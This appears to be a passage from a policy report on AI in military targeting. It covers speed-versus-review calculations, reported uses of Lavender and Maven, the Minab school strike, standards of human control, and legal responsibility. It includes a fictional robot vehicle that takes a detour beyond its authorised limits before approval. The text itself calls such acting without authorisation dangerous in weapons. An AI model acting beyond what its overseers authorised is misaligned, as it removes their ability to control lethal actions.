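A simple calculation shows when speed is worth the errors that come with it. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

Let V be the value of engaging a lawful target and L the loss from engaging anything else, with L = 5V. The software detects 95 per cent of real targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other objects. Missed targets and lapsed opportunities count as zero.

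Suppose the software examines 1,000 objects in a city, of which 10 per cent are lawful targets. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 targets and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 objects. If the weapon fires at every flag without review, the score is

95V − (45 × 5V) = −130V.

Even good software produces many false alarms when real targets are rare, as with the Patriot batteries in Iraq. If a weapon's errors are expected to do more harm than its correct decisions do good, the commander would do better not to use it.

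Now suppose that people review each flag carefully. They stop 80 per cent of the false flags, which leaves 9. But they also reject 5 per cent of the true ones, which leaves about 90. The review takes time, so 10 per cent of all chances to fire lapse. About 81 correct strikes and 8 wrong ones remain, and the score rises to about +41V.

A hurried review might lose no chances and reject no real targets, but stop only 10 per cent of the false flags. The score is then −107.5V, nearly as bad as with no review at all, even though a person has approved every strike. To break even, a review this quick would have to stop about 58 per cent of the false flags.

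In a missile attack, 98 of 100 radar tracks might be hostile. Unreviewed fire engages about 93 of them and makes a mistake only once in ten such attacks, so it scores about 93V. Careful review would catch most of these rare mistakes, but if 70 per cent of the chances to fire lapse during the review, the score falls to about 27V.

| Setting | Review | Correct engagements | Wrong engagements | Score |
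|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, 1,000 objects | None | 95 | 45 | −130V |
| City, 1,000 objects | Hurried | 95 | 40.5 | −107.5V |
| City, 1,000 objects | Careful, 10% of chances lapse | 81.2 | 8.1 | about +41V |
| Missile attack, 100 tracks | None | 93.1 | 0.1 | about +93V |
| Missile attack, 100 tracks | Careful, 70% of chances lapse | 26.5 | under 0.01 | about +27V |

The best choice depends on the share of real targets, the time available and how many mistakes the review catches. On a ship under attack, if 10 per cent of chances to fire lapse during the review, careful review is better than unreviewed fire as long as fewer than about 60 per cent of the objects are real targets. If 70 per cent lapse, that threshold falls to about 26 per cent. Lack of time is therefore a good reason to skip the review on the ship. It is a poor one in a city, where the review is better however many chances lapse,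 because a lapsed chance means nothing worse than a missed target.

A commander can also make the software stricter. Suppose a stricter setting detects 80 per cent of targets but wrongly flags only 1 per cent of other objects. In the city it would score +35V without review, nearly as much as the original setting scores with careful review. In the missile attack it would score about 78V, less than the original setting, because it would let more missiles through.

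*AI for Military Decision-Making*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends this kind of adjustment. It advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use decision support software, and to prepare those forces to change its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. It also warns that AI systems tend to fail in conditions that differ meaningfully from their training data. In the example, if the unit moved to another city and the rate of false flags doubled to 10 per cent, the careful review's score would drop from 41V to almost nothing. Doubling L to 10V would have the same effect.

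### Faults that every copy shares

These scores are averages, and two weapons with the same average can behave very differently. Over 100 engagements, a system with a 2 per cent error rate will make two mistakes on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 1.4,

and about 98 times in 100 the commander will see five mistakes or fewer. If all the weapons share the same fault, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the standard deviation is

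100 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 14.

In that case there is a 98 per cent chance of no mistakes and a 2 per cent chance of a hundred.

A hundred drones running the same program will tend to misread the same unfamiliar vehicle in the same way, whereas a hundred human gunners make mistakes for different reasons, such as tiredness, a dirty lens or a bad map. Real cases fall between fully independent and identical errors, but even a correlation of 0.1 between errors raises the standard deviation of the number of errors to 4.6.

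Shared faults are also hard to notice in advance. A unit that watched the fully shared system through one campaign would most likely see a perfect record and so trust the weapon more.

A fault in an autonomous weapon does more damage when strikes are faster, because more of them take place before anyone discovers it. If assessing a strike takes two days, a force that makes ten strikes a day will make about 20 under the same fault before it learns of the first mistake, and a force that makes 1,000 a day will make about 2,000. A commander could limit the damage by capping the number of engagements until the first results come in, which would be sensible for strikes on buildings but impossible when defending against a missile attack.

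People can catch some shared faults in time. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed that a targeting algorithm got worse when the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The soldiers were running exercises alongside the engineers, so they had time to notice the problem and someone to report it to.

Using several different programs would also help, but only if they drew on different sources of information. Two programs that used the same outdated database would produce the same wrong answer.

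### What the calculation leaves out

Because the calculation assigns a value to civilian lives, it implies that enough good strikes can make up for bad ones, which the law does not allow. The law forbids attacks directed at civilians, regardless of how many military targets the same commander has destroyed. An attack on a military target may lawfully harm people nearby, but the commander must weigh the expected harm against the advantage of that particular attack and take feasible precautions. An honest mistake after proper checks isn't automatically a crime, but a commander may not accept preventable mistakes in advance as part of the calculation.

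A score of +41V therefore doesn't make the eight wrong strikes acceptable or excuse the commander from looking for a review that would prevent them. The calculation is more useful for ruling out ways of using a weapon. If one scores badly even when the calculation lets military gains offset harm to civilians, it is a bad idea on military grounds too.

The calculation also treats every target as equally valuable, and it doesn't count bystanders killed in strikes on the right target. Armed forces rarely publish the error rates it needs, so it can be tested only roughly against real cases.

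### Lavender

The most detailed public figures on review concern Lavender, the Israeli system described earlier. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, reported that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched known militants. The list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point, according to *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024). The investigation, excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), also reported that officers knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were errors. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the target was a man.

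The IDF also told the Guardian that Lavender is not a list of people whom forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. These directives could exist even if officers spent 20 seconds on each name, as the sources said, because the army was describing its rules rather than what officers did in practice. But the two sides contradict each other on whether any AI system identifies militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) supports the sources to some extent, since it found that Israeli forces use digital tools to identify targets and that some of these tools rely on machine learning. However, Meyer's magazine, Fortune, could not verify the sources' accounts, and the review time and error rate come from the same investigation.

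If the reported figures are right, the check was too hurried to do much good. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male civilian. A 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 names would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly listed.

The reported figures also show a weakness in the calculation, which counts a strike as a success if it hits the right man, even if it also kills an entire family. With L = 5V, firing on a flag is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is correct exceeds 5/6, or about 83 per cent, and Lavender's reported 90 per cent is above that threshold. But the sources also said that the army was willing to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians to reach one junior militant, that it tended to bomb these men at home, and that the systems estimating how many other people were in the building were often inaccurate.

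Lack of time is also a weak explanation for the 20 seconds. A militant may be at a known address only briefly, but his name can sit on a list for weeks, so analysts could check his identity well before any strike. Ten minutes for each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or 39 eight-hour shifts for a team of 20. That is a lot of work, but analysts would have far more time than a ship's crew with seconds to respond to a missile. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the army's use of AI in the war was more about speed than accuracy. Even +972 Magazine's follow-up, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, doesn't blame the software alone and stresses that a human chain of command decided how to use it.

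### Maven and Ukraine

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines sensor data on one map, marks possible targets and passes strike requests up the chain of command. The most quoted claim about it is that 20 people can now do work that took 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim comes from Probasco's study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, for which she interviewed people involved with the system and observed one exercise. She reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 cell, which is widely seen as the most efficient in American history.

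The corps did this in exercises, where units fired at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The comparison is about efficiency, and Probasco gives no error rates for either group. Later accounts tend to omit this context. *Beyond Targeting*, for example, which she co-wrote, says only that 20 people accomplished in 2022 what had required 2,000. The saving in staff may well be real, but it does not show that the smaller team makes as few mistakes.

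Army leaders hope the system will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people made all of them, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all had to review each decision, they would have an average of 24 seconds each, about as long as the reported check on a Lavender target.

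In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. CSIS also says the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but the figures it gives all concern speed and scale. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues instead that people under time pressure find it difficult to verify AI recommendations independently. At more than 1,000 targets a day, IAPS's view is more plausible unless commanders spend some of the time they save on checking the recommendations.

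Evidence from Ukraine has a similar gap. The defence ministry's figure, a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes, counts only successes, so it can't show how often the guidance went wrong. There are clearly many possible targets, though. Matei and Reed describe an intelligence officer near Bakhmut whose system tagged thousands in one day. Checking 3,000 objects for one minute each would take 50 hours, so software has to do most of the sorting.

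This may be acceptable on a stretch of front that civilians have left, where most vehicles are military and the situation is closer to the missile attack than to the city. But the same war also reaches cities such as Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone killed three civilians and where the same software would detect many more objects that it should not attack.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. Most of what is known about the causes comes from officials involved in that investigation who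 spoke anonymously.

The error in the target's classification is well documented. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, whose navy still used other buildings on the block. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, where the school was still listed as a military facility.

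The officials describe several later chances to catch the mistake. The order for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the target-list preparation that used to take hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command, which carried out the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether it would have raised questions.

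The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If that is true, the mistaken strike resulted partly from a decision to accept a known risk, and better software might not have prevented it.

Much less is known about AI's role. The military entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. None of these accounts establishes whether a model or a person gave the school higher priority. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school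 strike* points out that the reporting doesn't show that an AI system independently decided to attack it. Central Command head Admiral Brad Cooper says that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

The officials do say that some of his staff relied too much on Maven. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter says that since the strike the company has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and that this function has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that software can help with checking, but also that some staff may have been counting on a check Maven did not yet perform.

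Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but carried it into decisions at unprecedented speed and scale while reducing the opportunities to verify it. The first claim is well supported. The second is plausible, but Maven's effect is difficult to separate from the effects of the staff cuts and the order to strike so many targets at once. Armed forces also made such mistakes long before Maven, as when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

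However, a force that strikes more targets will make more mistakes unless it also does more checking. If one in every 200 records in a database is badly out of date, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit one such site every two days on average, while a force that strikes 1,000 will hit five a day. Central Command's former team of ten could have reviewed every target at the old pace of 100 a day by taking ten each, but the one person left would have had to review 1,000 a day.

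Every review also relied on the same outdated record. Having analysts, lawyers and commanders all review a target adds little safety if they all use the same file. One person looking at a recent photograph might have done more to prevent the error than several more approvals.

As with the names on Lavender's list, there was plenty of time to check, because a school doesn't move. The military could have corrected the record at any time in the preceding years without losing surprise. Planners had a real reason for haste only in the last few days, since they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and a navy unit can leave its base once bombs start falling.

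### When rivals are faster

Supporters of faster weapons can reply that avoiding errors doesn't matter if an enemy accepts them and wins. If China or Russia lets software choose targets in seconds, they argue, an army that stops to check will lose its guns and radars first. It would then lose the war, and the civilians it was trying to protect would be worse off.

For missile defence, this argument is right, and armed forces acted on it long ago. Elsewhere it holds only if firing sooner means hitting more of the right targets. In the city example, a weapon firing without review sends 45 of 140 munitions, almost a third, at the wrong objects. An enemy who knew this could use decoys to raise that share. A rival with such a weapon would be faster, but would also use up its ammunition and turn the population against itself.

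The argument also treats the kill chain as one block of time. Suppose a strike takes an hour, with 50 minutes for gathering and passing on information, 5 for review and 5 for the munition to arrive. If software cuts the first part to one minute, the strike takes 11 minutes. Removing the review as well would bring it down to 6. Nearly all of the gain comes without anyone giving up a judgement about whom to kill. But the review, which used to be a twelfth of the total, is now almost half of it, so commanders will feel more pressure to cut it as everything else gets faster.

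Rivals may also not be as fast as people fear. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that China claims an advantage from merging its civilian and military technology, but that it was uncertain whether China could achieve this. It also examined ways in which military AI could make war between the United States and China more likely, including through its effects on decision-making.

According to CSET, leaders adopt AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy's intentions, but this adds a new uncertainty about whether the AI works. A faulty system might give them bad information and cause an unintended escalation. If they discovered during a crisis that an enemy had compromised a system they depended on, they might escalate deliberately before losing it. Matching a rival's speed can therefore make a country less safe, even if each system works as designed most of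 the time.

Two rivals might both prefer that people check targets carefully, but each would worry that the other was secretly skipping the checks. Neither can see the other's software, so neither can easily verify that the other is keeping a promise to do them. A country that slows down alone takes some risk, and the risk is greatest against an enemy whose weapons are both fast and accurate.

But a country can often carry out more strikes per day without shortening the review of each target, by adding reviewers who work in parallel. Giving ten times as many targets the same five minutes each takes ten times as many reviewers. If 20 people really can do the work of 2,000, the army has plenty of staff it could reassign to reviewing.

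## Human control and responsibility after delegation

Extra reviewers make a strike safer only if they know enough to spot a mistake and can still stop the weapon. Governments and researchers have proposed several standards for what people must know and be able to do once a commander has delegated the use of force to a machine. The standard chosen also affects who is held responsible for a strike that goes wrong.

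### Three standards

Campaigners and diplomats have mostly used the phrase "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a fear that autonomous weapons might operate over wide areas for long periods with no supervisor available. The phrase has no agreed definition, but the paper lists four elements that recur in the literature: operators must understand the weapon and the situation, they must have the means and time to intervene, thorough testing must show that the weapon behaves predictably, and accountability must cover the weapon's whole life.

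The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" sets no fixed minimum, and France's standard of "appropriate control" by a commander is similarly flexible. A French admiral told AFP that the scope of this control depends on how critical the system is and on the operational context (AFP's *'A moral red line'?*).

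"Meaningful human command" is the newest of the three. The philosopher Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023, and Hepworth and colleagues rebuilt it around mission command. In their version, a commander tells the machine the mission's purpose, the limits and when to report back, and the machine works out how to carry out the mission.

| Standard | Who | What they must know | When | Power to intervene |
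|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | The operator or supervisor | How the weapon behaves and what is happening around it | Before launch and throughout the attack | Change its settings, switch it off or stop one engagement, with enough time to decide |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Commanders and operators | Enough to use the weapon carefully and lawfully, which varies from case to case | At no fixed moment, so possibly only before launch | No general right to stop each engagement, but a weapon that cannot keep to the intended time and area must break off or ask |
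| Meaningful human command | The commander who sets the mission | What the machine can do and the risks of each option | Mainly before launch, then whenever the machine reports | Set the limits, answer requests and review the result, without constant supervision |

The standards give different results for a munition with no radio link. Nobody can stop it after launch, so it fails the usual test of meaningful human control. It could pass the American test if the commander chose the time and place carefully, and it could pass the test of human command if she also gave it clear limits. The American wording may allow even less human involvement. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the word "appropriate" leaves open whether monitoring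 is enough.

Hepworth and colleagues think meaningful human control defeats the purpose of autonomy because it brings back the radio link and the delay. But they define control as direct oversight of a system's actions, while many supporters of meaningful human control also count limits set before launch as control. Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. The remaining question is whether someone must be able to call off the weapon in flight.

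Hepworth and colleagues are more confident in machines than their evidence justifies. In 2020 Robert Bunker, a security scholar, judged that shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative applied only partly to armed robots. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes" for all four, with qualifications about function for two of them, and agree with Bunker that mutual trust does not apply. They base the change largely on a fictional story they wrote about a robot vehicle. The story illustrates what they mean by command, but it isn't evidence that a real machine would understand anyone's intent.

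### Before, during and after an attack

A commander has the most control before an attack, when she can fix the type of target, the area, the duration, and the number of weapons and strikes. Other people have made decisions even earlier. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes Australia's system, which starts with legal limits on a weapon's design and continues through testing, certification and training to the government's approval of a deployment. The targeting permissions and rules of engagement for a particular operation come only after that approval.

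In *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to diplomats, the ICRC said that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, in places without civilians and under close supervision. It also warned that militaries were interested in loosening all of these limits.

During an attack, control means watching the weapon and aborting if necessary. This requires a working link, a usable picture and enough time. If a munition takes 20 seconds to dive, the picture reaches the operator after 3 seconds, and she needs 10 to recognise an ambulance, she has 7 seconds left to abort. If the dive takes only 12 seconds, the munition hits before she recognises the ambulance, so the abort button makes no difference.

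After an attack, commanders can review what happened, correct the records and withdraw the weapon. These steps come too late for anyone the weapon has already killed, but they can prevent further mistakes. The review depends on evidence, which is scarce when a munition has no communications link and destroys its own log.

Commanders can partly make up for a lack of supervision by setting tighter limits beforehand. For example, a commander who cannot recall a weapon can send it to a less populated area for a shorter time.

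### A radar hunter with thirty minutes

Suppose a colonel launches a loitering munition against enemy air-defence radars. She limits it to one radar model, inside a square of farmland ten kilometres on each side, for 30 minutes. Reconnaissance has found three such radars there, and her staff have checked that there are no civilians near any of them. The munition can attack once. If it finds nothing, it disarms itself and lands in an empty field.

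The commander doesn't know which radar the weapon will hit. But she can describe every strike she has permitted it to make and explain why each would be lawful, so it is fair to say she has authorised whichever one occurs.

If the munition searches for six hours, the colonel still knows what it will attack but loses track of what is near the target. These radars travel on lorries, and one that was alone in a field at noon may be parked beside a clinic by five. With a radio link, she could recheck the area and renew her authorisation every half hour, instead of giving one authorisation for all six hours.

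If the commander widens the square to 50 kilometres a side, it takes in a port. The area is then 25 times larger and the search 12 times longer, so the munition has 300 times as much opportunity to meet something that her staff haven't checked. The enemy may have put the same model of radar on a building that civilians also use. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC raised this danger about radar-hunting munitions in an interview with AFP's *Robots tueurs* (2026).

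If the target description changes from the one model of radar to "any radar that could help shoot down aircraft", harbour and airport radars might fit it, and the software has to decide which of them do. The colonel then doesn't know what kind of object she has told the munition to destroy.

Sending 40 munitions instead of one makes matters worse, because the commander's staff judged the harm of a single strike and because all 40 may misread the same harbour radar. If the communications link is also cut, the commander can't tell the munitions that the radar crews surrendered an hour after launch. Gisel makes a similar point about soldiers who surrender or are wounded after someone has activated a weapon but before it fires.

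The order would be "destroy enemy radars" throughout. The colonel began to lose control over how it was carried out when she extended the time, and had lost it by the time the software was choosing what counted as a target. An officer who looked only at the munition would have missed this, because the munition barely changed.

### Writing the decision down in advance

Devitt proposes that commanders use an "advance control directive" to record such decisions while they still have time to think. She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Commanders likewise decide now about something a machine will do later, when they may be out of contact or too slow to intervene.

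A commander would prepare each system's directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, using simulations. They would slow the simulation down for a fast system, such as one that answers cyberattacks, to examine each decision, and speed it up for a slow one, such as an undersea drone that meets nothing for weeks, to keep everyone's attention. Senior commanders would need to understand the directives for every system under their command.

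Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the document. It would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather in which tests support its use, the permitted missions, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would separate what the manufacturer designed from what the commander authorised, so that each could be held responsible for their own part. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records for later review. In the original radar case, it would specify the model, the square, the half hour and the single attack.

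A directive also has to cover inaction. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat full of people. Someone should decide beforehand whether the vessel may reveal its position to help them.

As she acknowledges, advance care directives in medicine have often failed to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot foresee every combination of symptoms and treatments. Directives also carry less weight when the patient was poorly informed or discussed the matter only once. By the same reasoning, a directive that a tired colonel signs ten minutes after first seeing it would carry little weight.

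A more basic flaw in the analogy is that patients accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander accepts risks mainly on behalf of other people, including civilians who never agreed to them. Devitt points out that commanders risk legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but the civilians still haven't consented. A directive can therefore show who made the decision and why, but it doesn't make the decision right. Devitt claims only that if using an autonomous weapon is justified, there should be a directive that explains why.

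Events may also depart from what the document anticipates. Devitt assumes that the machine will take only the actions people have authorised, but in the story by Hepworth and colleagues it goes beyond them. A robot vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery, with orders to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour when the vehicle is halfway through it, and approves it.

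Proceeding before approval arrives is good judgement in an ambulance, because the passenger may die if it stops. The same habit would be dangerous in a weapon, because no one can authorise a strike after it has happened. Most offensive weapons can safely default to holding fire and letting the target go. Choosing a default is harder for a ship's missile defences, because the ship may be sunk if they hold fire. Their directives therefore have to say what the system should do when it is unsure.

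### Whether control still earns trust

In *Trust in AI*, a paper that RUSI published with the defence company QinetiQ, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that a promise of meaningful human control no longer secures trust. They say that AI is advancing too quickly and spreading through too much of command, and that more oversight of the technology will not stop people from misusing it. They would rather have commanders learn enough about a machine to work with it and challenge it. The National (2022) highlighted their point that operators tend to intervene "even in situations where the AI is better placed to make a decision".

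QinetiQ sells military technology, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't make it wrong, since a ship can be sunk if its crew doesn't use a sound missile defence. Trust and control are also in some tension, because a commander needs to trust a weapon less the more easily she can stop it. McFarland treats them as two possibly incompatible ways of shaping the relationship with a machine.

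The best reply is that armies have often promised human control but provided only human approval of a system's choices. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that adding a human at the end of a process gives only the appearance of control, because earlier stages have already shaped the choice and automation bias makes the approver likely to defer, especially under stress. She prefers to spread control over a system's whole life, from research and testing to use and evaluation. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher in Paris, asked in comments to AFP what supervision would ensure that an operator exercises judgement instead of rubber-stamping a recommendation.

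An army could test which diagnosis fits its own units by having instructors add 20 wrong targets to an analyst's queue during an exercise. If the analyst approves 18 of them, his control is nominal, and he needs more time, better information or permission to say no. If he catches 18 but neither soldiers nor the public trust the system more than before, Balis and O'Neill's diagnosis fits better.

Even then, armies could not drop human control, because trust is only one reason for it. Balis and O'Neill say their paper is not directly concerned with law or ethics, but a commander has legal duties in an attack whether or not performing them makes anyone trust her weapons.

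### What the law asks of the people who attack

The main written rules are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The rules apply to the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. An autonomous weapon, like any other munition, cannot owe a legal duty.

Distinction requires commanders to attack only combatants and military objectives, and to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The duty to take precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not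 military or that the harm would be excessive.

Distinction requires the colonel with the radar hunter to know that the signal she has chosen identifies only military radars in that square. She needs to know the place as well as the weapon, because a signal that identifies only military radars over farmland may also match civilian radars over a port.

Proportionality requires a commander to judge the military value of a target, which changes during the battle. Destroying a radar an hour before friendly aircraft arrive may save several crews, but destroying it after they have gone home achieves much less. Software may estimate how many people are nearby, but it will not account for a cancelled raid unless somebody enters that information. Devitt stresses that the commander has to make this assessment herself. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information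 available, so honest belief alone is not enough.

The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to reconcile with a weapon nobody can see. If no one is watching the target, nothing about it will become apparent. Concluding that the duty therefore never arises would reward commanders for making themselves unable to see the target. It is more sensible to require the colonel to allow for this before launch, by choosing a shorter time or an emptier area. If she has a munition with a radio link that would do the job equally well with less danger to civilians, the duty to take feasible precautions favors using it.

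These duties require people to know enough, while they can still choose, to judge the strikes that may follow, but they do not require a person to approve each engagement. Under this reading, the colonel's first order was lawful but her last one was not.

### Command responsibility and its limits

Command responsibility is much narrower in criminal law than among soldiers, who say that a commander is responsible for everything her unit does. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or, in the circumstances, should have known about them, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent them or have them punished. The standard case is a colonel who hears that her captain is shooting prisoners and does nothing.

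This rule does not fit a weapon, because it depends on someone else committing a crime. A munition has no intentions and cannot commit one, and the colonel cannot discipline it. The law therefore treats her as the attacker and judges her decision to launch. If she deliberately sends the munition against civilians, she is guilty of a war crime, just as if she had used a rifle.

Most cases will be less clear, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means going ahead despite a known risk, but carelessness usually isn't enough. A colonel who neglects to read a test report could cause 20 deaths without committing a war crime. Her army can still discipline her or remove her from command, and her state may owe compensation for unlawful attacks by its forces even if no court convicts anyone.

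Command responsibility is still useful one level up the chain of command. A general who knows that his colonels are using radar-hunting weapons over a port in ways that amount to crimes can be liable for failing to stop them. But the "should have known" part gets harder to apply as the pace of strikes increases. The general can plausibly say that nobody could have followed a thousand strikes in a day, although a court might answer that he chose that pace.

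### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that autonomous weapons create a worse problem than the limits of criminal law, because nobody at all would deserve the blame for what they do. Andreas Matthias set out the general argument in 2004, in an article on machines that learn:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
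2. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict or control.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of the things it does.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. His argument runs as follows:

1. War can be just only if somebody can justly be held responsible for such deaths.
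2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned users of the machine's limits, since making its own choices is what they built it to do.
3. The commander is not responsible, since her orders did not determine the target.
4. The machine is not responsible, since it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe a related gap between legal and moral responsibility. They are especially worried about emergent behaviour, in which the parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody programmed. Two programs that each passed their own tests might together send a weapon to the wrong place.

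Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a weapon. They are right about the chain, but it can show investigators whom to question without showing that any of those people did anything wrong.

A stronger reply is that although the commander may be unable to predict the particular strike, she can often predict the risk, and she chose to take it. A man who fires into a foggy street can't say whom he will hit, and nobody thinks this excuses him. Likewise, whoever fields an unpredictable weapon is answerable for that choice. If the weapon is so unpredictable that she couldn't even estimate the risk, that was a reason not to field it.

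This reply closes most of the responsibility gap for present weapons. Sparrow's example requires a machine that chooses to kill prisoners for reasons of its own, and a munition that misidentifies a harbour radar does not make that kind of choice. A smaller gap remains where many people each made a reasonable decision and the combination was deadly. In that case, someone can still owe the victims an explanation and compensation, even though nobody deserves punishment. People treat many fatal accidents involving ordinary machines this way, though Sparrow might object that it isn't enough for an intentional killing of prisoners.

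The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame will fall on the wrong person. She argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and so protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, automation shaped what the operators saw and could do.

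Devitt applies this to soldiers. She suggests that besides the "bad apples" who knowingly break the rules, there are "cooked apples", competent people whom a badly arranged system has deprived of judgement, information and the ability to act. On her account, they are not responsible for the outcome. The analyst who has seconds to approve each name on a list is in roughly this position.

Requiring human approval can make matters worse, because it guarantees that there is a person to blame, whether or not he could have stopped the machine. Hepworth and colleagues propose holding the whole human-machine team to account instead, which would spare the operator but might spread responsibility so thinly that no one has to answer for an error. A fairer rule is to blame people in proportion to their control over the outcome. The people who decided how many targets to strike and how many reviewers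 to employ had more influence over the errors than the person who gave final approval.

### A commander who trusted a tested system

Suppose the radar hunter made 5 mistakes in 1,000 realistic trials over farmland. The colonel reads the report, keeps to the test conditions and launches one munition within the original limits. It hits a farmer's lorry carrying a weather radar and kills him. Her staff had checked the area properly and found no sign that he was coming.

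Devitt lists the usual moral conditions for blame: the person was free to decide, knew the relevant facts or could have foreseen the result, and could have acted differently. The colonel was free to decide and could have acted differently. She also knew that the chance of an error was roughly one in 200. But every weapon, including the artillery she might have used instead, carries a small, known risk. If she had weighed that risk against what the strike would achieve and had no feasible way to reduce it, she was not at fault.

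She still has to answer for the death. She should report it, help investigators find out what happened, and stop using the munition until she knows whether weather radars confuse it. Ramos took responsibility this way at Khowst, where his trust in his men had also been reasonable.

She would have been at fault if the facts had been slightly different. She might have relied on tests over farmland when she launched over the port, or on a report about an earlier version of the software. Or a sergeant might have told her the week before that the munition had chased a weather balloon's transmitter. In each case, the evidence would not have supported her trust, even if it was sincere. If her general had ordered her to use the munition before the tests were finished, most of the fault would have been his, though she would still have had a duty to object.

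The general's position differs from the colonel's even if everyone follows the rules. An error is unlikely in any single launch, but across 1,000 launches at least one is about 99 per cent certain, and he should expect around five. He can't say he didn't foresee them. He has to justify the programme knowing that it will probably kill people by mistake, and show that he looked for a way to prevent it. If the colonel launches a second munition the next morning, before anyone has examined the lorry, she can no longer call the weather radar a surprise.

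## What governments now require of commanders

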